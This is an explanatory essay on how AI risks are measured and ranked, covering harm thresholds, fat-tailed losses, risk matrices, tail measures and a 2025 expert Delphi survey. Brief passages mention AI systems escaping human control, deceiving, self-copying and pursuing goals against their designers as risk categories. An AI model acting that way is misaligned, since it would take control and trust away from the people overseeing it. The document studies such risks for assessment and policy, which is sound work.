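Researchers who study global catastrophes usually mean something much larger by "catastrophic." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but still allows eventual recovery. Saeri and colleagues point out that a well-known forecasting tournament also set its threshold at 800 million people, but counted only deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts the 1918 flu as a catastrophe, although it killed 50 to 100 million people, only about 3% to 6% of those then alive. The flu therefore meets the 10% threshold only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and survived.

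| Source | People | Money | Value of the people threshold, if all died |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $10 trillion |
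| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, "catastrophic" | About 800 million affected | – | About $8,000 trillion |

The thresholds for people range from 50 to 800 million, a factor of 16 million. The relative weight given to lives and money also varies. If a life is valued at $10 million, SB 53's thresholds for deaths and money are close, and those in the earlier version were equal. On the same basis, OpenAI has a lower threshold for deaths than for money, while the Delphi study (a survey in which experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers) has a much lower threshold for money.

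Even one company may use more than one threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of a critical biological capability as one that could cause "millions of deaths". That is about a thousand times the company's minimum for severe harm.

These thresholds suit different purposes. A legislature that wants developers to report dangers early has reason to set a low one, and researchers who worry about the collapse of civilisation have reason to set a high one. But comparing probabilities that refer to different thresholds is misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 5% chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths in the next five years, a 0.5% chance of contributing to a million, and a 0.01% chance of contributing to 800 million. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as "the chance of an AI catastrophe".

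### Time, victims and recovery

A severity score also depends on the period over which the assessor counts the harm. Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that experts could draw on visible trends but still allow for sudden advances in AI. Suppose a faulty AI system at a chemical plant pollutes a region's groundwater, which costs $3 billion a year for 50 years, while a cyberattack destroys $20 billion of equipment in a day. Over five years the pollution costs $15 billion, less than the cyberattack, but over 50 years it costs $150 billion, more than seven times as much as the cyberattack. A short period therefore makes slow harms, such as rising inequality, seem less severe relative to sudden ones.

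The severity of a harm also depends on who bears it. A loss of $10,000 may be trivial to an investment fund and ruinous to a pensioner, but on a scale in dollars the two are equal. *AI Harmonics* (2025) instead ranks groups of victims by how severe harm to each would be, then measures how often each type of harm affects each group. This way, an analyst only has to decide which group's harm is worse, not by how much. People can agree on a ranking more easily, but a ranking can't show whether one grave harm outweighs ten lesser ones.

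A severity scale may leave out some possible victims. The Delphi study did not directly cover harm to animals or to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights column for AI systems, which many found difficult. They caution against reading the resulting low scores as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, severity also depends on whether anyone can put the harm right. This is not always clear. When a bank reimburses a fraud victim, it may save that person from ruin, but the bank and its customers bear the loss instead.

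*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which deals with AI systems that escape human control, rates severity and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 100. The mildest events do little harm and are fairly easy to contain. Others do great damage, but people can eventually contain them, though this may take a lot of resources. The worst, such as human extinction, are permanent.

The Delphi scale mentions reversibility mainly in its column on the environment. Scoring reversibility separately is more informative, since a costly power cut and a permanent loss of political freedom require different precautions. But an assessor who has already counted 50 years of damage should be careful about adding a penalty for persistence, because part of that penalty would count the same damage twice.

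### Adding up small harms

If an AI service overcharges 200 million people by $100 each, every loss is negligible on the Delphi scale, but the total is $20 billion. Barrett and colleagues tell organisations to look for small harms that accumulate over time, or that are correlated because many people use the same system. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident separately on an expanded version of the Delphi scale, with 13 types of harm, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. SB 53 also misses these harms because it only covers harm from a single incident.

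Adding up a harm across everyone it affects can make a trivial harm look severe. If a chatbot wasted one minute for each of a billion people, the total would be about 1,900 years, or 24 lifetimes of 80 years, but few people would let 24 people die to prevent it. One solution is to record how badly a harm affects each person as well as how many people it affects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does this with three grades from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. The wasted minute is imperceptible however many people lose one, while a scam that empties a pensioner's savings may be crushing. The same distinction applies to financial totals, since $20 billion in overcharges of $100 each does less damage to people's lives than $20 billion in scams that empty pensioners' savings.

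### Total harm and added harm

If scammers using AI steal $20 billion but would have stolen $12 billion of it without AI, AI adds only $8 billion. That $8 billion is the marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline without it.

CSET's framework applies this idea strictly, counting a harm as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase use the example of a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The crash was not an AI harm, because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check. The test is harder to apply to fraud. A scammer who used one chatbot could usually have used another, so each developer could argue that the victim would have lost the money anyway, even if the scam would have failed without a chatbot.

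The result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model looks acceptable compared with the last while the total risk keeps rising. If each model were 5% riskier than the last, the risk would double after about 15 releases.

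Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release a model, since withholding it would prevent only the harm it adds. But it's a poor measure of how much attention a problem needs, because victims lose the full $20 billion, and a better system for blocking suspicious payments could save some of the $12 billion as well. An assessor should report both the total harm and the added harm, and measure the added harm from a fixed date so that the baseline doesn't rise over time.

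### Harms that people refuse to price

Some people object to putting certain harms on the ladder because rights are supposed to protect people from being injured for others' gain without their consent. Suppose policing software would save a city $50 million but wrongly jail 20 people. If the city priced each wrongful imprisonment at $2 million, the total would be $40 million, and the software would seem worth buying despite violating those people's rights. Prices based on what people would pay also tend to rise with income, so they can make an injury to a rich person look worse than the same injury to a poor one.

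Another practical objection is that discrimination and human rights violations are difficult to express as clear estimates, even in words or rough scores, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Numbers can hide this uncertainty and look more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare very different risks or divide up a budget.

The usual reply is that refusing to compare harms still ranks them. A government that spends $100 million on preventing fraud and nothing on preventing wrongful arrests has put fraud first, whether or not anyone assigned either harm a value. A ban on all rights violations, whatever the benefit, ranks those violations above other harms. Like NIST's rule on when to stop, such a ban needs a minimum probability, since almost any police tool could contribute to a wrongful arrest. Setting that minimum involves weighing the violation against something else.

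This reply is right that comparison is unavoidable, but the comparison doesn't have to be in dollars. People can judge that jailing 20 innocent people is worse than losing $50 million without naming a price for each prisoner. The Delphi scale avoids explicit prices for political harms, but it implies some odd ones by putting an authoritarian takeover at the same severity level as a $100 million loss. An explicit comparison would at least have made the problem easier to notice.

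Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk standards do not require a single value for each risk. An assessor could therefore report the different kinds of harm side by side. For the invented model, the entry for fraud would show $20 billion a year, part of which victims could recover. The entry for the pandemic would show $2 trillion of damage, including deaths, which are irreversible. The entry for inequality would describe a slow and possibly lasting change, without a figure. A minister with one budget would still have to choose among the risks, but could see which lives, losses and rights were at stake.

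## Combining likelihood and severity into an order

Two analysts who agree on the likelihood and severity of every risk can still rank the risks differently if they combine the estimates by different rules. In the invented case, the fraud and the pandemic tie under the most common rule. Other rules give the pandemic a hundred times as much weight as the fraud, or no weight.

### Expected harm as a decision rule

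The simplest numerical rule ranks risks by expected harm, largest first. Under this rule, the fraud and the pandemic tie at $20 billion a year, and the rise in inequality has no place in the order.

The main argument for this rule depends on repetition. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses, each with a 0.2% annual chance of a fire, expects 200 fires a year and will seldom see fewer than 170 or more than 230. Similarly, a government that faces thousands of unrelated risks and always prevents the most expected harm will probably suffer less total damage over the decades than under any other rule, because good and bad luck largely even out.

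The argument for averaging losses weakens as a single loss gets larger. The world economy could absorb a $2 trillion pandemic, so averaging that loss over many years is defensible. A disaster that ended civilisation would leave no later years to average it with. The rule also counts every dollar equally, although each remaining dollar matters more to a society that has lost most of its income than to a rich one.

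### Losses with heavy tails

Expected harm is an average, and for some kinds of loss the average is unstable. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, contrast pandemics with car accidents, heart attacks and falls from ladders. An infectious disease could kill a thousand times as many people next year as this year, because each infected person can infect several more, while deaths from ladder falls will not increase that much.

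A distribution of losses has a heavy tail, also called a fat tail, if the chance of ever larger losses shrinks slowly. The standard example is a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α, for any x above m

Here m is the smallest loss in the range and α sets how quickly the chance falls as losses grow. A loss twice as large is a quarter as likely if α is 2 and half as likely if α is 1. When α is 1, the larger losses make up for their lower probability, so the average loss is infinite.

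The invented pandemic hides this problem because it always costs $2 trillion. Suppose instead that there is a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that costs more than $1 trillion, and that α is 1. The chance of a loss is then 0.5% above $2 trillion and 0.25% above $4 trillion. Each doubling of the largest loss that the analyst includes adds about $7 billion to the expected harm.

| Largest loss included | Expected harm per year | Compared with the fraud ($20 billion) |
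|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $7 billion | Lower |
| $4 trillion | $14 billion | Lower |
| $8 trillion | $21 billion | Slightly higher |
| $64 trillion | $42 billion | More than twice as high |

The ranking depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. Cirillo and Taleb studied 2,500 years of epidemics and concluded that deaths follow a distribution with no finite average. They do not think the real risk is infinite, since the number of people is limited. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) advises against basing decisions about such risks on an average unless there is a good reason to treat the case as different.

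However, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the data and found the evidence inconclusive. A power law may fit, but so may distributions without a fat tail. Choosing between them is hard because the candidate curves differ most for the largest epidemics, where there is the least data. An analyst can still repeat the ranking with several cut-offs, as in the table, and report whether the order changes.

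### The dismal theorem

Some catastrophes raise a deeper problem than the choice of a cut-off. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) asked how much a society should give up today to have slightly more in a future that might be disastrous. Under conditions he considered quite general, the amount has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

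The argument starts from the idea that a dollar matters more to people who have little. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.

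The next step concerns how much future consumption might vary. If economists knew the spread exactly and the outcomes followed a bell curve, extreme falls would become unlikely faster than an extra dollar became valuable, and the average would be finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for the possibility that the true spread is larger than it looks, the bell curve turns into a distribution with a fat tail. For a very large fall, whose size on a logarithmic scale is y:

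- the value of an extra dollar grows in proportion to e^(ηy)
- the probability shrinks in proportion to y^(−(n + k)), where n is the number of observations and k reflects prior knowledge.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the average value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, no matter how many observations there are.

Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He made the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. With η at 2, one plausible figure for that payment puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and a figure ten times as high puts it at 0.1%. An extra dollar at the floor is worth 10,000 times as much as a dollar today in the first case and a million times as much in the second. The answer therefore depends heavily on where the floor caps the loss, and nobody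 knows how to set it.

The theorem matters less for a risk whose losses are limited to a small part of what a society has, such as fraud, where thieves can't steal more than people own. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI may have no comparable limit, and analysts have few or no past cases from which to estimate how widely the losses could vary.

### Nordhaus's reply

In the main reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem needs very strong assumptions and that a fat tail is not enough by itself. In a simplified version of the model, the average becomes infinite only if risk aversion is greater than one plus the exponent of the tail, where a lower exponent means a fatter tail. Nordhaus estimated exponents of about 2.3 to 4.5 from past economic disasters, most of them in data on 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With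 an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is twice Weitzman's figure and higher than economists normally observe.

Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that losing everything is infinitely bad. If it were, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Societies accept tiny risks of destruction when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

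The evidence from 188 countries is weaker than it looks. A country whose economy collapsed in those decades could still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, but after a worldwide catastrophe there would be no outsiders to help. The data contain no such event, and this lack of relevant observations is the problem Weitzman described. Nordhaus shows that the infinite result depends on assumptions that an analyst can reasonably reject, but a finite average can still depend mostly on guesses about events that nobody has seen.

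Nordhaus offers a test for whether very unlikely disasters should affect a decision. Suppose planners are deciding how close to a fault line people may build. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and settle on 100 metres. They then lower the threshold to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the answer stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the extreme cases dominate the decision. An AI developer could likewise check whether its preferred safeguards change as it considers less likely disasters.

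Nordhaus concluded in 2010 that no one had yet found a clear case in which the answer never converges. He still listed "robotic enslavement", along with asteroids and financial meltdowns, among the possible disasters that justify careful attention to the tail.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

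A two-by-two grid is enough to see the problem. Put likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1, and cut both at 0.5.

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 0.5 or above** | Medium | High |
| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has an expected harm of 0.065 and falls in a medium cell. A risk that scores 0.375 on both scales falls in the low cell, although its expected harm is 0.141, more than twice as much.

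The likelihood and severity of each of these risks add up to 0.75. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain that Cox used risks of this kind, where likelihood falls as severity rises. Every low-rated risk here has an expected harm above 0.125, and every medium-rated risk has one of 0.125 or less. A manager who always dealt with medium risks before low ones would therefore get every such choice wrong, whereas tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

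Lists of AI risks often have this pattern, because they mix common harms with rare disasters. If severity on the grid is measured as a share of $2 trillion, the invented fraud has a likelihood of about 1 and a severity of 0.01, and the invented pandemic has the reverse, so both rate as medium. Another invented risk, a 40% chance each year of a financial crash that costs $800 billion, scores 0.4 on both scales and rates as low. Yet its expected harm is $320 billion a year, sixteen times that of either the fraud or the pandemic.

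A larger grid makes such errors smaller but can't eliminate them. Risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher likelihood must go with a lower severity, while the edges of a cell are horizontal and vertical. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three modest requirements from Cox's paper:

- Every risk in a red cell, the top rating, should be larger than every risk in a green cell, the bottom rating.
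- A small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red.
- Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the top and bottom of the scale.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A risk in the lowest band of likelihood is green however severe it is, because that band includes probabilities close to zero. An organisation may prefer to colour "rare but catastrophic" red, but disasters with a one-in-a-trillion chance will then also get top priority.

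Likelihood and severity bands that each span a factor of ten handle rare events better, but two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

Scoring adds further errors. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises a study of the oil industry by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes a scale whose top category begins at $20 million. A $50 billion loss, about the size of BP's after its 2010 oil spill, would get the same score as a $20 million one. Of 30 papers the researchers reviewed, 25 gave worse risks higher scores and five gave them lower scores. This sounds harmless, but it can reverse a ranking when people multiply the scores. Consider a very likely, mild risk and a moderately likely, somewhat worse one:

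| | Mild risk | Worse risk | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Worse risk |
| 1 is worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Mild risk |

### Why organisations still use matrices

The errors may be less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, a pattern that can cause such errors, but the matrix still put the infections with the largest calculated risks in a higher category than the rest. The risks within the low category covered a thousandfold range. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added artificial data points that fitted the same pattern. These results are only modestly reassuring, because the sample was small and contained no high risks, so the test could not show whether a matrix ranks the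 highest risks correctly.

Matrices are also easy to use. Britain's National Health Service wants a tool that staff in different jobs can apply consistently to clinical, financial and reputational risks, and few of those staff could build a statistical model. ISO says that matrices sort risks quickly, but that ratings vary a lot between users and that you can't add up several low risks to make a medium one. Standards bodies recommend matrices, and managers like having a coloured chart to discuss in meetings.

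Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices lead to better decisions and found none. Vatanpour and colleagues advise using a matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them. This seems right for AI. A matrix is a reasonable way to display risks, as long as the underlying estimates appear beside it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows assessors to label a cell with an expected rate of loss, such as £45,000 a year, which at least shows the size of each risk. But if a company has numbers good enough to place a risk in a numerical band, it can multiply the risk's likelihood by its severity and rank it by the result.

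### Measures of the worst years

A steady loss and a rare disaster can have the same expected harm, so banks and insurers often add a measure of the tail, meaning the rare, extreme losses. Ziosi and colleagues mention two such measures, value at risk and conditional value at risk, as ways to summarise a full distribution of losses.

Value at risk at the 99% level is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 99% of years. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. For the fraud, both are $20 billion, because the loss is the same every year. For the pandemic, the worst 1% of years are exactly the years with a pandemic, so the conditional value at risk is $2 trillion, a hundred times that of the fraud.

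The pandemic's value at risk is zero, because 99% of years pass without one. A government that ranked by value at risk would put the fraud first and ignore the pandemic. Conditional value at risk is the better measure for catastrophes because it accounts for the size of losses beyond the cut-off.

The result also depends on how many bad years go into the average.

| Years included | Fraud | Pandemic |
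|---|---|---|
| All years | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Worst 10% | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Worst 5% | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| Worst 1% | $20 billion | $2 trillion |

The first row is expected harm. Rows further down the table give more weight to disasters. No calculation can show which row is correct, because the choice depends on how much a society wants to avoid its worst years. Tail measures also need the data that are hardest to get, since a century of records contains, on average, only one year from the worst 1%. When losses have a heavy tail, the average of the worst years is even more sensitive to the largest possible loss than the average of all years is.

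### Thresholds that trigger a response

Some rules do not multiply likelihood by severity. A threshold rule sets a limit in advance and requires action if a risk exceeds it:

act if P(damage of at least S) > p*

Suppose a regulator allows at most a 0.1% yearly chance of damage above $1 trillion. The pandemic exceeds this limit tenfold, but the limit does not apply to the fraud. If the regulator also limits ongoing damage to $10 billion a year, the fraud causes twice the allowed damage. Both risks then require action, and the limits alone do not determine which should come first. The regulator could start with the risk that exceeds its limit by the larger factor, but that order would depend on how strictly it had set each limit.

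In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with a response to each tier fixed in advance. If no safeguard could bring a system down to an acceptable level, the developer would not deploy it. As an illustration, they suggest that an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable.

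These pairs fit expected harm only if the serious harm is between about 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. That ratio might hold for a major power cut and a data breach, but a pandemic is so much worse than a data breach that it would need a much stricter limit than 1%. A table of tiers should therefore state how large a "serious" harm is.

For risks that nobody can quantify well, Caputo and colleagues would base tiers on scenarios. The full scenario would be the top tier, and partial signs of it would be lower tiers. This approach can include inequality, which a ranking by expected harm leaves out. For example, a sustained fall in wages for one group of workers might count as a lower tier. If scenarios don't work either, the developer would base the tiers on what the model can do.

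Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies use capability thresholds in different ways. Some, such as Meta, stop development or release when a model crosses a threshold, while others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. A report that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore mean very different things depending on the company.

Any threshold has the advantage of committing a company before it has a finished product to sell. The disadvantage is that nearly identical risks can be treated differently, since a risk of 0.101% triggers a response and one of 0.099% does not. Somebody also has to choose the limit, which Caputo and colleagues describe as an important political question that governments have so far left to AI companies.

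### Worst cases and irreversible harm

A worst-case rule ignores likelihood and ranks risks by the most damage they could do. The pandemic comes first at $2 trillion, and the fraud second at $20 billion. The rule can make sense when any estimate of probability would be a pure guess. But almost every option has a terrible worst case. Releasing a model might help someone cause a pandemic, and withholding it might prevent scientists from finding a vaccine in time. A government that looked only at worst cases would have no way to choose between releasing the model and withholding it.

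Precautionary rules are narrower and give priority to harms that people could not undo, even when the evidence is incomplete. Part of the case for them is compatible with ranking by expected harm. Suppose two suspected harms each have a 10% chance of being real, and each would cost $100 billion if it is. Conclusive evidence will arrive in a year, and precautions until then cost $5 billion per harm. A government can reverse the first harm for $20 billion if it turns out to be real, but it can't reverse the second.

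The expected cost of waiting is $2 billion for the first harm (10% of $20 billion) and $10 billion for the second (10% of $100 billion), so spending $5 billion on precautions is worthwhile only for the second. A simple comparison of likelihood and severity would not have shown this difference.

In the running example, precaution gives nearly the same order as the UN Guiding Principles, with the pandemic first and possibly inequality ahead of fraud. But precautions can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients who would have benefited from a delayed medicine. Caputo and colleagues want developers to consider benefits alongside risks, but acknowledge that nobody can yet measure the benefits of AI well enough to compare them reliably.

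### Can tiny probabilities dominate everything?

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a principle that fits both expected harm and precaution: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a formula:

lowest probability worth attention = tolerable expected harm ÷ severity

If a society tolerates $1 billion of expected harm a year from any one source, it can ignore a $20 billion harm if the chance of it happening in a given year is below 5%, but it can ignore a $2 trillion harm only if that chance is below 0.05%.

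The principle faces a well-known objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause an enormous disaster if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty. But however low a probability you give it, the stranger can name a disaster large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better choice. Policymakers who followed the same reasoning could spend their whole budget on the most far-fetched scenarios.

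If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would amount to a loss of $80,000 trillion. A scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of causing that each year has an expected annual harm of $80 billion, four times that of the fraud. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is $80 million, a tiny fraction of the fraud's. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

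Price accepts the objection as reasonable in general but considers it irrelevant to AI, where leading scientists claim probabilities "very far from tiny". Price compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could threaten the species. The comparison does not specify whether the limit should apply per year, per model or per use, and the choice would make an enormous difference.

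This reply works as a reason to take catastrophic AI risk seriously at all, but it doesn't help much with ranking the individual scenarios that make up that risk, some of which may really be extremely unlikely.

Another reply is to limit the severity assigned to any outcome. Nordhaus suggests treating the collapse of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, so that a small enough probability always makes a risk negligible. This stops the mugger from raising the stakes forever, but somebody has to set the limit. If it is too low, a disaster that kills everyone counts hardly more than one that kills a tenth of the population.

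A simpler approach is to ignore any risk with a probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million a year. But many small chances can add up to a large one, so an organisation that uses a cut-off should apply it to the total probability of each kind of catastrophe, not to each way it could happen.

It also matters why someone believes a probability is above zero. We have no more reason to think that paying the stranger will prevent a disaster than that it will cause one, so the two possibilities roughly offset each other. But biologists can describe the steps that lead to the pandemic and say which precautions would make each step harder. A practical rule is to include a vast harm in the calculation only if there is a plausible way it could come about, and then to test how much the ranking depends on the probability assigned to it.

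### The largest risk may not be the best one to work on

All of the rules so far rank problems, but a government spends money on solutions. The amount that a measure achieves is the difference it makes to expected harm:

benefit = expected harm without the measure − expected harm with it

Suppose the same budget could either cut the fraud by 5% or lower the pandemic's yearly chance from 1% to 0.9%. The first option prevents 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion a year. The second prevents an expected loss of 0.1% of $2 trillion, or $2 billion a year. The pandemic programme therefore prevents twice as much expected loss, although the two risks are the same size. If the fraud cost $30 billion a year, it would be the largest risk on the list, but cutting it by 5% would prevent only $1.5 billion a year, so the pandemic programme would still be the better use of the money.

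Cox makes the related criticism that the categories in a risk matrix can't show an organisation how to divide its resources. A red cell shows that a risk is large, but not how much it would cost to reduce. In the extreme case, Nordhaus points out, a disaster that no policy can prevent has no effect on which policy to choose, however terrible it is.

The benefit of a measure can be as uncertain as the risk. Banks could check within a year or two whether fraud had fallen by 5%, but nobody could observe a fall in the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 0.9%, because most years would pass without one either way. If the government thought the pandemic programme had only a 40% chance of working, its expected benefit would be $0.8 billion, and the fraud programme would come first. But a strong preference for measurable results would lead a government to neglect rare disasters, because their prevention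 is almost always invisible.

The best choice can also change as the government spends money. The first budget may pay for the easiest precautions against a pandemic, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If a second budget of the same size would lower the yearly chance only from 0.9% to 0.87%, it would prevent $0.6 billion a year, and the government should spend it on reducing fraud instead. The best plan then divides the money between the two risks, which a ranked list can't show.

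A ranked list can also make it easy to miss measures that reduce several risks at once. All three invented risks involve the same model, so its developer might check the identity of heavy users. Suppose this costs the same as either programme, cuts the fraud by 4% and lowers the pandemic's yearly chance to 0.93%. It reduces each harm less than the programme aimed at that harm. But each year it prevents $0.8 billion of fraud and $1.4 billion of expected pandemic harm, and the total of $2.2 billion is more than either programme achieves alone.

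## What experts and forecasters say when asked to rank AI risks

Every method of combining likelihood and severity requires estimates, but for most AI risks nobody has the records needed to make them. Researchers therefore ask specialists and experienced forecasters for their judgement. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries the same questions about 24 AI risks. The answers suggest a group of leading risks but no clear top risk.

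### How the Delphi study worked

Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Universities employed 102 of them, and frontier AI companies employed nine. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The panelists answered anonymously and gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons for them, and could change their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements caused only by a misunderstood definition.

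For each risk, the experts divided their 100 points among the five severity levels once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their current practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

One expert, rating discrimination under business as usual, gave 70 points to "substantial" harm (level 3), 30 to "severe" harm (level 4) and none to catastrophe (level 5). This gives a severity score of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. The study averages such scores to get the mean severity for each risk.

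### Five risks in a near tie

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to things like democracy or privacy on a similar scale.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
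| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm that people cause deliberately with AI. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" means errors that AI systems spread unintentionally.

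First and fifth place are only 0.05 apart. False information would have tied for first if each expert who rated it had moved five of their 100 points up one level. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, and all five include 17% to 18%. Overlapping intervals give little reason to rank one risk above another, though they don't prove that the two are equal.

The intervals also measure only how far the average might move if a different sample of similar experts had answered. If such experts are generally too pessimistic or too optimistic, the whole interval will be in the wrong place.

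Mean severity is also a questionable way to rank catastrophes. In dollars, each level of the scale starts at least a hundred times higher than the one below, but averaging the levels treats them as equally spaced. Suppose one risk is certain to cost $1 billion (level 4), while another has an even chance of costing $100 billion (level 5) or $100,000 (level 2). The first has the higher mean severity, 4 against 3.5, although the second has fifty times the expected cost.

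Misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, seems to be a real case of this. The panel gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information, yet it did not make the top five by mean severity. Some panellists doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, while others thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". Both groups put many points on the lower levels, which pulls the mean down. For readers concerned mainly with disasters, the chance of catastrophe column is more useful than the mean.

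### What mitigations would change

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- power centralisation (11%).

All 24 risks remained above 5%. Competitive dynamics fell the most among the leading risks, from 16.6% to 7%. Environmental harm, which was not in the first top five, is now level with weapons. That result comes from the smallest group of raters in the study.

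Surprisingly, the experts gave inequality a probability, even though nobody in the invented case could put a figure on it. They could do this because the severity scale also has levels for harm to rights and for unequal treatment, so raters didn't need to work out a cost in dollars. One panellist argued that inequality is so entrenched that automation could make it worse even with safeguards.

A government can't tell from these falls whether $1 billion would do more good if spent on laboratory security or on unemployment insurance. The main reason is that the study did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how easy each risk is to reduce. Saeri and colleagues also kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short on purpose, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. In addition, risks that start high have more room to fall.

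### Why the probabilities can't be added

Adding the probabilities of the individual risks doesn't give the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. Eighteen risks have at least a 10% chance of doing so. Counting those at 10% and six others at 5% gives a total of 210%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

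1 − (0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 89%

But the risks are not independent. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, the outbreak could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A race between developers does harm indirectly, by making other disasters more likely. If every catastrophe on the list were part of the same event, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the chance of the most likely risk.

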